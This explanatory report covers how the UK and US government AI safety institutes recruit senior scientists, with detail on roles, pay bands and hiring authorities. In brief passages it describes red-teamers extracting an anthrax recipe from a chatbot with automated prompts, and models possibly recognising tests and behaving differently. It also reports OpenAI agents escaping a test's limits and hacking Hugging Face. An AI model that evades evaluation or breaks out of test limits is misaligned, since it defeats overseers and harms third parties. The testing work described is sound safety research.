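# Recruiting senior technical leaders into government AI safety institutes

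## The institutes and their senior technical posts

A government AI safety institute is a research body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, studies ways to make them safer, and advises ministers or officials. Britain and the United States each announced one in November 2023, and several other countries have followed. The institutes are small, and much of their work depends on a handful of senior scientists who could instead work for a university or a frontier lab (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models). Governments have competed with industry for specialists before, but it is unusual that the best candidates often work for the companies whose products the institute tests.

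The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the fullest public records. The US government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

### What an institute does

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a visit to UK AISI in May 2026, when four experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The experts belonged to a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. It passes its findings to the company, which tries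 to fix the fault and reports back. Other tests measure what a model can do without restrictions. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

Much of this work happens before a model's public release. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public for fear of its hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. CAISI has comparable arrangements. In June 2026, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before and after release.

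Besides testing, the AI Security Institute researches safeguards against misuse, alignment (whether a system reliably behaves as its makers intend) and control (how to oversee a system that may not). It also has more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute measures capabilities together with developers and recommends ways to reduce the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute can also advise the prime minister directly. In late November 2026 its leaders addressed a letter to him, which was published on the institute's site the same day that Downing Street released it (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

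CAISI, which is housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a more commercial brief. Its focus areas include the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, security, and tracking competition with China, according to slides from March 2026 (NIST, 2026). The centre is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing.

Neither institute can force a company to act on test results. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and companies work with CAISI voluntarily, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. It is less clear how much access the testers have. The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained, whereas the institute claims privileged access to the companies' development approaches. Both may be true if the access is partial and varies by company. Either way, each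 company decides how much to show. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. That September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked the government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

### Names, parent departments and money

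The British institute goes back to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the pace of development had surprised even them. His government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented its work to Parliament as part of protecting national security and fighting crime (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

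The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham abolished the department in his first week as prime minister. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes it as answering to a new unit around the prime minister. The two descriptions are similar, since the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet contains both No 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions. Four months later, the institute's website still carried DSIT's name.

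The American institute began in the same month as the British one, inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a compiled reference page and not a strong source, dates the announcement to the Bletchley summit and gives an initial budget of $10 million. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI and kept it within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month. The third name follows from President Trump's September 2026 order, which directed every department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre's careers page had the new name by the end of that month.

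CAISI formally reports to the director of NIST. But two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director, so one person held both posts in the formal reporting line.

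Published figures for the size of UK AISI look inconsistent mainly because they cover different groups of staff. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026. The institute claims more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams for which it gives no number. If the institute is right, the newspaper's figure either covers only technical staff or underestimates the total. A figure in the "hundreds", which also circulates, can only be right if it includes all staff. The technical headcount is the useful figure for recruiting scientists, and it has been steady. The institute was already advertising a technical team of 100 in August 2025.

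CAISI is much smaller, though NIST gives no headcount on the careers page. NIST lists six teams there, describes them as small, and marked all six as not hiring in its 30 September 2026 update.

UK AISI reports a budget of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026 (about $1.33 to the pound). CAISI's yearly $10 million is between an eighth and a ninth of that, close to the Associated Press's "about one-eighth". The New York Times also gives £360 million as UK AISI's government backing, but this cannot be an annual sum, since it would last about five and a half years at the current rate. The figure of about $15 million sometimes given for CAISI includes a technology-fund loan on top of the yearly $10 million. Even with the loan, CAISI would have about a sixth of what UK AISI spends. The gap in resources is probably wider than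 the gap in funding, because UK AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

By November 2026 CAISI had apparently stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, judging by the questions from Congress that the Associated Press describes. The Associated Press reported that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but around the same time NIST was inviting comments until February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task. A scientist weighing an offer might care more about the loss of the safety reports than about the budget.

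### Director, chief scientist, research director, chief technology officer

Outsiders often treat these titles as interchangeable. They describe quite different jobs, and only some of them need a scientist.

The director runs the institute and answers for it to ministers and Parliament. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date in the recess (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The post calls for someone who knows how government works. De Zoete had advised the government on AI, helped to establish the institute and founded a technology company before his appointment, which UKTN reported in August (*AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). His predecessor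 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and had worked in government since 2007 (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, 2025). CAISI has had particular trouble keeping a director. Its last permanent one resigned in July 2026 after three months (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026).

A chief scientist is the institute's most senior scientific adviser. The chief scientist has a large say in which questions the institute studies and how strong the evidence for a finding must be before the institute relies on it, but does not run the organisation. The job requires a long record of original research and, preferably, experience leading research at a frontier lab. In mid-2026 UK AISI's chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving. He and the institute's research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google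 DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

UK AISI has advertised the research director's job in detail. Under the AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025), the successful candidate would propose a new team or take over one of three existing ones: Safeguards, Control, or Cyber and Autonomous Systems, which studies hacking and the ability of AI systems to act without people. In a later version, the AI Security Institute's *Research Director London, UK*, the director would be in charge of the vision, plans, standards and recruitment of a team of 10 to 30 people, and would work with the chief scientist and the chief technology officer on strategy for the whole institute. Candidates needed a proven record of leading research teams, either in a senior industry post or as head of an academic laboratory, and typically five or more years of research in modern machine learning. They had to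 commit to at least 12 months. The institute was open to secondments, in which a person works there temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere.

The chief technology officer at UK AISI had a broader job than at most technology companies, where the post covers engineering. Jade Leung, who was the institute's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, had earlier led the governance team at OpenAI. The government credited Leung with helping to build the institute's technical research capability and programme of work (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). From August 2025 Leung was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The job therefore needed someone who could build a research organisation and explain its results to politicians, and it is not clear that many people can do both. When Leung stepped back, the Cabinet Office promised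 a new adviser for the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer.

American titles differ from the British ones. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* listed a director and a chief technology officer in 2024, but no chief scientist. The nearest equivalent was probably Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety. The British institute's titles are also somewhat inconsistent. In November 2026 its website described both de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as directors, although Burnikell's own title is chief strategy officer.

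### Why the civil service could not supply the scientists

Ministries normally fill senior posts by promotion. UK AISI did that for some of its management, with some success. Nate Burnikell, for example, is a career civil servant who joined the service through a diversity internship and later worked on supply chains and the response to COVID-19. The official biography *Nate Burnikell* credits him with setting research strategy and leading the institute's technical research and evaluation teams as deputy director of its research unit. A capable official can therefore manage AI research, so the case for recruiting outside scientists has to rest on a narrower need than management.

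Part of the job is judging unpublished work. A team testing a model before release has no outside literature on it, and may know little about how the company trained it. If the model fails a dangerous task, the team leader has to decide whether it lacks the ability, the test was badly built, or the model recognised the test and behaved differently, a possibility that UK AISI also studies. When the team has only days to report, as in the Mythos case, it has no time to commission a review. Someone who has trained and tested similar models will have seen some of these failures before. UK AISI recognised the need for such experience in its advert for a research director, which placed the post outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital and data jobs because the role needed deep expertise in frontier AI safety and machine learning.

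The institutes' lack of legal power is a second reason to hire well-known scientists. A regulator with the right to inspect can do its work even if companies dislike or underestimate it, but an institute that depends on voluntary access has to persuade a company's researchers that its findings are sound and worth acting on. Those researchers are more likely to listen to someone whose work they already respect. This is an inference from how the system works, and no one has tested it by comparing institutes with and without well-known scientists. Still, UK AISI recruits on that assumption, since it expects research directors to deal with frontier labs at a senior level.

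Senior scientists are also supposed to bring in junior ones. Young researchers who turn down company salaries want, among other things, to learn from somebody good, and UK AISI asks its research directors to develop junior and mid-level staff and to raise the standard of technical hiring. The institute does attract such researchers, including Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads its red team and who went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. It is harder to tell from their public statements whether he or others came because of particular senior scientists. UK AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality, while CAISI requires US citizenship, which rules out many of the researchers who work at American labs.

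Government did have technical talent of its own. GCHQ employs AI specialists, and UK AISI's interim director in 2025 had led an AI research laboratory during his government career. But people with that background can rarely point to published work, so a frontier lab or a doctoral student has little to judge them by. Outside candidates with the right record are scarce too, and most already have well-paid work. In October 2026, more than a year after it first advertised for research directors, UK AISI was still inviting expressions of interest in the post. This may not indicate how many candidates it turned away or lost, because the institute lets applicants propose their own teams and so has good reason to keep the invitation open.

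## How the UK institute found and persuaded its research leaders

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the new taskforce, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants, and only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. Rajkumar had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD that April to join the department. Within eight months the taskforce had become an institute and had three research directors, including a team leader from Google DeepMind.

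### The first appointments, June 2023 to May 2024

Hogarth was an investor rather than a scientist. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. The UK government's press release of 18 June 2023, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, emphasised his connections in the AI sector, which were probably more useful for recruiting than his commercial experience. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and agreed to sell some of his AI holdings. The release did not state the post's working hours or end date. Ministers gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce so that its chair could make decisions without waiting for the department. Hogarth could therefore offer candidates a budget and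 a short reporting line to the prime minister, but he had no research organisation to show them.

The first recruits were university scientists. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named Yarin Gal as research director in its first progress report, on 7 September. Gal led a machine learning group at Oxford and kept his post there as associate professor, so the taskforce presumably had only part of his time. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge with a research group on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit and returned to academia and advocacy after about six months. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment. None of the four had to give up a career to join, which must have helped the taskforce recruit when it was 11 weeks old and the summit was eight weeks away.

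Jade Leung was the first of the institute's later leaders to join from a frontier lab. At OpenAI, she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most kinds of work), including safety protocols for the company's coming models. She joined the institute in October 2023 and was its chief technology officer by the following May, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The job was apparently full-time. When she also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, Transformer remarked that the institute was no longer her sole focus.

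Rumman Chowdhury, another October recruit, did not stay. She had led a machine learning ethics team at Twitter and was running her own organisation, Humane Intelligence, when she joined to work on the social harms of AI. By February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to look for other ways of working together, partly so that she could continue her other projects. Part-time arrangements let the institute make its early appointments quickly, but it then had to compete with its scientists' other work for their time.

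The next appointment was Chris Summerfield, whose Oxford college announced it on 23 January 2024 (Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*). Summerfield is a professor of cognitive neuroscience who studies how people learn and make decisions, and he took charge of the institute's research on how AI affects individuals and society. He had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up, and an older University of Oxford profile lists a post as staff scientist there. He kept his Oxford chair. A later profile, the University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield*, lists both jobs and an active research group, but not how he divided his time between the two jobs.

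On 5 February, Hogarth (2024) announced Summerfield and Geoffrey Irving as research directors in *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's third progress report. Irving had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. Including Gal, the institute now had three research directors.

Hogarth measured progress in hiring by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 years in June 2023, 50 by early September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. This was the institute's main indicator, but it is a poor measure of research leadership. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 technical researchers Hogarth reported in February, they averaged about seven years each. He credited Irving, the institute's most prized recruit, with eight years in machine learning, so Irving added only slightly more to the total than an average member of the team.

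In July 2023 a possible recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might hire some good people, but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving. Hogarth repeated the remark with some satisfaction in the report where he announced that Irving was joining. The institute was already using its senior scientists to recruit others, and in the same report Hogarth invited applications from researchers who would love to work with Irving, Summerfield, Leung and Gal.

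### Irving's move from Google DeepMind

Irving had co-led a team at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove theorems, then led safety and alignment teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He is best known for debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers too difficult to check directly.

Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024, after spending the months between on family travel, walks around London and some mathematics. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) described him as still working at DeepMind in February, but he is the better authority on his own dates. The institute announced his appointment about two months before he started, so it could use his name before he began work.

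The institute persuaded Irving partly by letting him define his own job. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says that while he was deciding, he asked what he would work on if other people already had evaluations (tests of what a model can do) covered. Someone asked what he thought, so he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard and concluded that there was plenty to do. Evaluations made up most of the institute's technical work when he arrived, but he soon spent most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough. He had also asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he doesn't say how many there were or name them, and people tend to consult others who think like them.

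Irving gave two main reasons. One was that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every known technical approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the problems for years. Irving's argument also depends on the claim that researchers will probably find good solutions if they have enough time. Without that claim, slow progress might be a reason to stay at DeepMind and speed the research up. With it, the priority is to gain time, but a company under market pressure finds it hard to slow down by itself. Governments can help companies and countries to coordinate, but only if they understand the risks, so a scientist can do valuable work by informing them.

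His other reason was that technical work close to policy was, he thought, even shorter of people than other safety work, especially senior researchers. One more senior person would therefore add more at the institute than in a lab's safety team. The argument applies to the next person to move, and Irving accepted that it would be bad if everyone did. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he said more bluntly that many safety researchers at the labs were wrong to stay and should join governments. He expected them to object that nobody else was pursuing their research agenda. He replied that they should think of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge, and that the lab would probably pick up some of what they dropped. That may be true of most researchers, but it is less convincing for the few who can set a research direction and build a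 team around it, whom the institute finds hardest to recruit.

Irving also had a more personal motive. He thought that safety work in a lab also speeds up AI progress in general. He believed the benefits outweighed this in many cases, but the tradeoff made him uneasy from day to day, and working for an organisation devoted to safety was a relief. Recruiters can only appeal to this motive in people who already feel this unease, but a lab can't remove it by offering a higher salary.

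Irving published these reasons after he had taken the job, in an essay that ends by inviting readers to apply, so the essay may well make the job look better than it was. But he had already made the argument about coordination in a statement to the press in February 2024, before he started. He said that companies, governments and civil society had to work together, and that this required deep capability within government. So he did not invent the reasons afterwards to justify the move.

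Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, Irving stood by both reasons but had changed his mind about what he was giving up. When he left DeepMind, he had thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He had assumed that most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, which has the strongest models and the computing power. "This was a bad take!" he wrote. Some work does go more smoothly in a company, such as experiments that need full-scale training runs or complete access to a model's internals. But he now thought that the companies' safety teams, partly through groupthink, pursued a fairly narrow set of strategies, and that outside organisations had far more room to try others than he had realised.

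A scientist who joins the institute does not have to give up research, and Irving could honestly tell candidates so. But his scarcity argument had compared government only with the labs. If independent research is worth as much as he now thinks, a non-profit is a serious alternative, and Irving himself left in 2026 to start one. Only government can offer one of the two strengths he sees in the institute. He writes that its work is sometimes good because it is in government, and sometimes because it is an independent organisation full of talented people.

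He told 80,000 Hours that this meant being close to national security, to policy and to other governments. He said foreign governments sometimes listen only to governments. When the institute presented its findings together with those of METR and Apollo Research, two independent testing organisations, the findings got more attention than the two organisations would have had alone. In his first few days, officials also asked him to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, which came out of the May 2024 AI summit in South Korea.

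### The research director advertisement

Irving had become chief scientist by January 2025. On 27 August that year the AI Security Institute advertised for research directors to take over one of three existing teams or build a new one.

Much of the job lay outside the director's own team. Besides mentoring and dealing with frontier labs, the director would help decide which questions the whole institute should study, and would work with national security partners and allied governments. Someone who wanted to spend most days on experiments would probably have disliked the job.

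The institute would consider team leaders from industry at the Senior, Staff or Principal level. "Senior" is usually the lowest of these ranks, so job titles alone ruled out few experienced researchers. Candidates also needed a clear view of which research would most advance AI safety, and the ability to turn that view into teams, plans and results. This condition was harder to meet, because many good team leaders carry out an agenda that someone else has set.

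The institute also usually required five years of machine learning research in areas such as evaluations, safeguards, alignment or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), which ruled out more people. An applicant in August 2025 would have needed to start by August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so most of the people whom ChatGPT drew into the field would not have qualified.

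Of the earlier appointees, Irving easily meets these criteria. Gal and Summerfield would have qualified as heads of academic laboratories, but the advertisement required at least three days a week in the London office, which a professor could hardly manage without a secondment or a lighter university workload. Leung had specialised in governance and probably would not have met the machine learning requirement, although the institute had by then done well with Leung as chief technology officer for over a year.

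The 12-month minimum was a concession to candidates. A year is short for a research director, who might need months to hire a team, but it lets someone from a lab treat the job as a break from their career rather than the end of it. Some of the institute's staff call their time there a government "tour of duty", according to The New York Times. A secondment would make the break safer by keeping the old job open, but the institute said only that it might be able to support one.

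Location narrowed the field further. The institute may hire technical staff of almost any nationality and can sponsor their visas. But the advertisement stated a strong preference for candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. A researcher moving from San Francisco could therefore meet the nationality rules but not this preference. The institute had announced a San Francisco office in May 2024 to attract people there, but the research director's job was in London.

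No one has published a count of the people who meet all these requirements. The most obvious candidates are leaders of safety teams at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and professors who can get leave from universities within reach of the city. Some leaders of non-profit research groups would also have had the right experience, though the advertisement did not mention them. Other candidates live abroad and would have to move their families as well as change jobs. Nearly all of these people already run a team and have a research agenda, and would have to hand over both.

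### What the institute offered instead of money

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second progress report that October that the hardest challenge in building the taskforce was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply, and the leading companies also offered prestige and good opportunities to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", the taskforce wrote. The pay gap has not closed. Most technical staff earn at most £145,000, and many of them gave up packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times.

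A scientist who needed models to study would not have joined for the mission alone. The taskforce first promised that researchers in government would have the same resources for safety work as they would at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It could not keep this promise in full. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in 2023 the government asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and the companies flatly refused. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it. They settled for testing the models on the companies' own computers. In return, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. Irving told TIME that, with this level of access, some experiments were possible only at the labs.

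The institute can offer researchers the chance to test models from several competing companies before release, whereas a researcher at one lab normally has deep access only to that lab's models. Leaving a lab is a bad trade for a scientist who studies the inner workings of models, but it looks much better to someone who wants to know how well safeguards hold up across the industry. Two of the three teams in the 2025 advertisement did mainly that kind of work, testing safeguards and dangerous abilities from the outside.

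Access to ministers is harder for a company to match. Leung told TIME that a body that represents the public should make decisions about AI, and that only governments could legitimately provide one. The careers page advertises work with the prime minister's AI adviser, and Irving tells prospective research directors that very senior decision-makers want to understand AI. But this offer depends on politicians staying interested, which a recruiter can't promise. The institute has already worked under three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham.

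The institute also promises opportunities to publish and freedom to do research without pressure to build products. Irving's whiteboard and the invitation to propose a new team suggest that researchers can indeed choose their topics. But the New York Times reports that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, which an academic whose career depends on papers would have to consider.

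Hogarth and his colleagues have called the organisation a start-up inside government since 2023, although the taskforce conceded in its first report that it followed the same rules as everyone else, including Treasury controls on spending and the department's policy on conflicts of interest. Irving still told 80,000 Hours that the institute was slightly less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he joined, because it was small, and became a little more bureaucratic as it grew. In *Reflections on AISI* he adds that friction with the rest of government has in many ways decreased, because good results earned the institute more freedom. Both can be true if size and government rules cause different delays. But Irving is only one source, and a senior and friendly one, so a new team leader waiting for approval to hire might describe the institute differently.

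The hiring process for technical staff also resembles a technology company's. Candidates take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders.

Irving said in the interview that the institute hires strong junior researchers much more easily than senior ones. The offer may explain why. On its careers page, the institute promises talented recruits that they will own important problems early, and Irving adds that world-class research leaders will mentor them. Someone who already runs a team at a lab needs neither. The institute can mainly offer that person influence on government and the feeling of doing the right thing, both of which Irving named when he explained his own decision.

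### Directors came from government

The government filled the director's post from within, so it did not have to persuade anyone to leave a lab. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, came in 2023 from 10 Downing Street, where he ran the prime minister's domestic private office. He had previously led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team for the first year of the pandemic and worked on the Brexit negotiations. Hogarth, who said he was still learning to speak "civil service", thanked the prime minister for releasing Ilott. The move did not harm Ilott's career, and in autumn 2025 he became interim director general for AI at DSIT.

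His successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. He had also led an AI research laboratory, which made him the closest to a scientist of anyone who has held the post. But Transformer, which broke the news, predicted that the appointment would cement the institute's focus on national security and strengthen its links with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont served as interim director for less than a year. UKTN reported in August 2026 that he was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete would take over. De Zoete had experience outside government and had taken his start-up, Look After My Bills, through the American start-up programme Y Combinator in 2018, but ministers already knew him as an adviser.

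The government replaced the director twice in about a year, while the institute was still looking for research directors. The turnover also matters to scientists, because the director decides how much of the promised freedom they get. A research director who answered the August 2025 advertisement, started that autumn and stayed for the minimum 12 months would have worked under two directors.

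## Hiring routes and pay ceilings

A scientist who accepts an institute's offer still needs a legal route into government, and that route largely determines their salary, how long they stay and how long they wait to start. Britain hires most recruits through one route and adjusts pay within it. The United States has at least seven routes, with different pay ceilings and exclusions, so a candidate's current employer can matter as much as their record.

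### Open competition in London

UK AISI recruits under civil service rules, which require appointment on merit after a fair and open competition. Ministers can encourage a particular scientist to apply, but the institute normally has to advertise the post and assess the other applicants too. This slows hiring, but it also makes it harder for critics to call an appointment a favour, which is useful in a small field where the recruiters know many of the candidates.

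UK AISI has more freedom over pay. Each civil service grade has a salary range, but the research director's post is exempt from the standard framework for digital and data jobs. The institute also gives technical staff in general a technical allowance on top of the salary for their grade, so it can pay a scientist much more than a policy official of the same grade without promoting the scientist.

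In its August 2025 advertisement, the AI Security Institute listed the usual pay for senior technical staff as £105,000 to £145,000. It would consider more for a research director and set no upper limit. Recruiting staff did not explain how the institute would benchmark a candidate's pay until the assessment, so a team leader at a lab had to start applying without knowing whether the offer would be £145,000 or well above it.

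Recruits must complete vetting before they start. All of them need a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, the lowest level of British government vetting. The institute prefers a counter-terrorist check as well, and some posts may need a higher clearance than that. The advertisement gave no timetable for the checks, though a candidate may be able to work out a notice period at a lab while waiting for the results.

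### Direct hire and the General Schedule

Most US federal jobs belong to the competitive service, in which an agency scores and ranks applicants by set rules. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the ranking where candidates are scarce or the need is critical. ExecutiveGov (2019) reported that NIST had extended its use of the authority to scientific and engineering posts in its upper pay bands. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has since authorised direct hire for technical AI jobs across government until 2028, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an America First Policy Institute brief (Mahmood, 2026).

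CAISI used this route to advertise for technical staff on its Frontier Assessment team, which evaluates American and foreign models. Every applicant who met the minimum requirements would go to the hiring manager, without scores or the usual preference for military veterans.

The minimum requirements were an odd fit for a research scientist. Applicants had to show four general skills, including customer service, and reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé. A degree did not count towards qualification. The higher of the two grades required one year of experience at roughly the level below, including leading technical teams. A research lead from a frontier lab would easily meet that requirement and would probably start at or near the top of the pay range, with little prospect of a raise.

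Direct hire speeds up selection but does not raise the pay ceiling. The General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, has 15 grades and a supplement for expensive cities. In Washington, the maximum for its top grade, GS-15, was $195,200 in 2025. NIST uses its own system of broad pay bands, but its maximum is the same. In December 2025, NIST (2025) offered $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI evaluation post in Washington or San Francisco. Two months later, after the annual rise, the range in NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) was $121,785 to $197,200.

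Bonuses can add more than the advertisements suggest. According to Mahmood, an agency can pay an annual bonus of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with OPM's approval, as long as total pay stays within $250,600 (the 2025 limit). Someone on $195,200 with a 25 percent bonus would receive $244,000, so an agency can get within $6,600 of the limit without OPM's approval. But bonuses are discretionary, so a candidate can't count on them when comparing offers.

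The job is also less secure than federal employment used to be. CAISI could extend the appointment to as long as four years without a new competition. It could also require a one-year trial period, after which employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. A scientist who left a lab for the job would then risk losing it by default after a year.

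### Posts above the General Schedule

Agencies have two kinds of post for specialists above GS-15: scientific or professional (ST) posts for researchers and senior-level (SL) posts for other experts. The Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet members and other top officials, sets the pay ceiling for both. In 2026 the ceiling is about $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system and about $210,000 at others. Neither kind of post is meant for someone who mainly manages people, so CAISI could justify one for a chief scientist more easily than for the head of a large team.

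NIST has a better-paid hiring route that few outsiders seem to know about. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the commerce secretary can appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff without regard to the usual laws on hiring, grading and pay. Their pay is capped at the vice president's official salary, about $290,000, whether they come from a frontier lab or any other employer.

NIST has only 15 such posts, however, and CAISI has to compete for them with laboratories working on everything from semiconductors to cybersecurity. The authority also expires on 9 August 2027, eight months after a scientist negotiating in December 2026 might be appointed, and the law does not specify what happens afterwards to the pay of people already in post. The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* allows the Energy Department up to 60 appointments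 but sets a lower pay ceiling than NIST's, at Level II of the Executive Schedule (about $228,000, the same as an ST post).

### Temporary posts and loans

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, compared three further routes in a study of how the government could bring in AI experts during a crisis. It chose them because they suit people who serve for days, weeks or a few months at a time. These routes therefore fit an adviser better than a research director, and CAISI would have to extend them beyond short-term service to fill a senior post.

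Schedule A is a group of authorities for jobs where the usual competitive examination would be impractical. One covers critical needs, but only for 30 days, with one 30-day extension. Another lets an agency employ university faculty for up to 130 working days a year. A third supports fellowships and industry exchanges for up to four years. This is probably the closest match for a research lead on leave from a lab, although the agency would first have to set up the programme. OPM can create new Schedule A categories without Congress, so an administration could change this route faster than most of the others.

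Schedule A is part of the "excepted service", the large category of federal jobs outside the competitive service, but its pay generally follows the General Schedule. Moving a job into the excepted service therefore does not raise its pay ceiling unless the appointment also has its own pay authority. This complicates a common recommendation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that CAISI pay its senior researchers above GS-15 through ST and SL posts or through the excepted service.

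Expert and consultant appointments are open to anyone, including lab employees. Their pay is capped at the GS-15 base rate, excluding locality pay, which was about $163,000 in 2025. An appointee can instead waive the government salary and keep one from an outside employer. Experts and consultants may not do the work of the agency's regular employees or fill in for missing staff. They may lead a project, but they may not supervise federal employees or make final policy decisions. Under this authority, a lab scientist could advise CAISI on how to design a test, but running the evaluation team would almost certainly break the rules.

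Someone who works on an irregular, as-needed basis can stay indefinitely. An expert who works more than half-time can stay for one year and extend once for another year.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a university, non-profit or federally funded research centre can lend an employee to an agency. The employee must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended once, by up to two more. After four continuous years, the employee must return to the lender for at least 12 months. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays. They can agree to keep the employee on their home salary, and a foundation can give the lender money to cover it.

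The Act excludes for-profit companies from lending staff, even public benefit corporations, which have a stated social purpose alongside profit. That rules out Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's position is less clear because it combines a non-profit with a for-profit business, and eligibility might depend on which one employs the candidate. METR could probably lend staff, as could Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control.

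Under the rules that the Institute for Law & AI describes, a researcher at an excluded company could apparently resign, join an eligible non-profit and go on loan 90 days later. But the researcher would still lose the lab's pay, and the non-profit would have to want to hire someone who planned to leave almost immediately.

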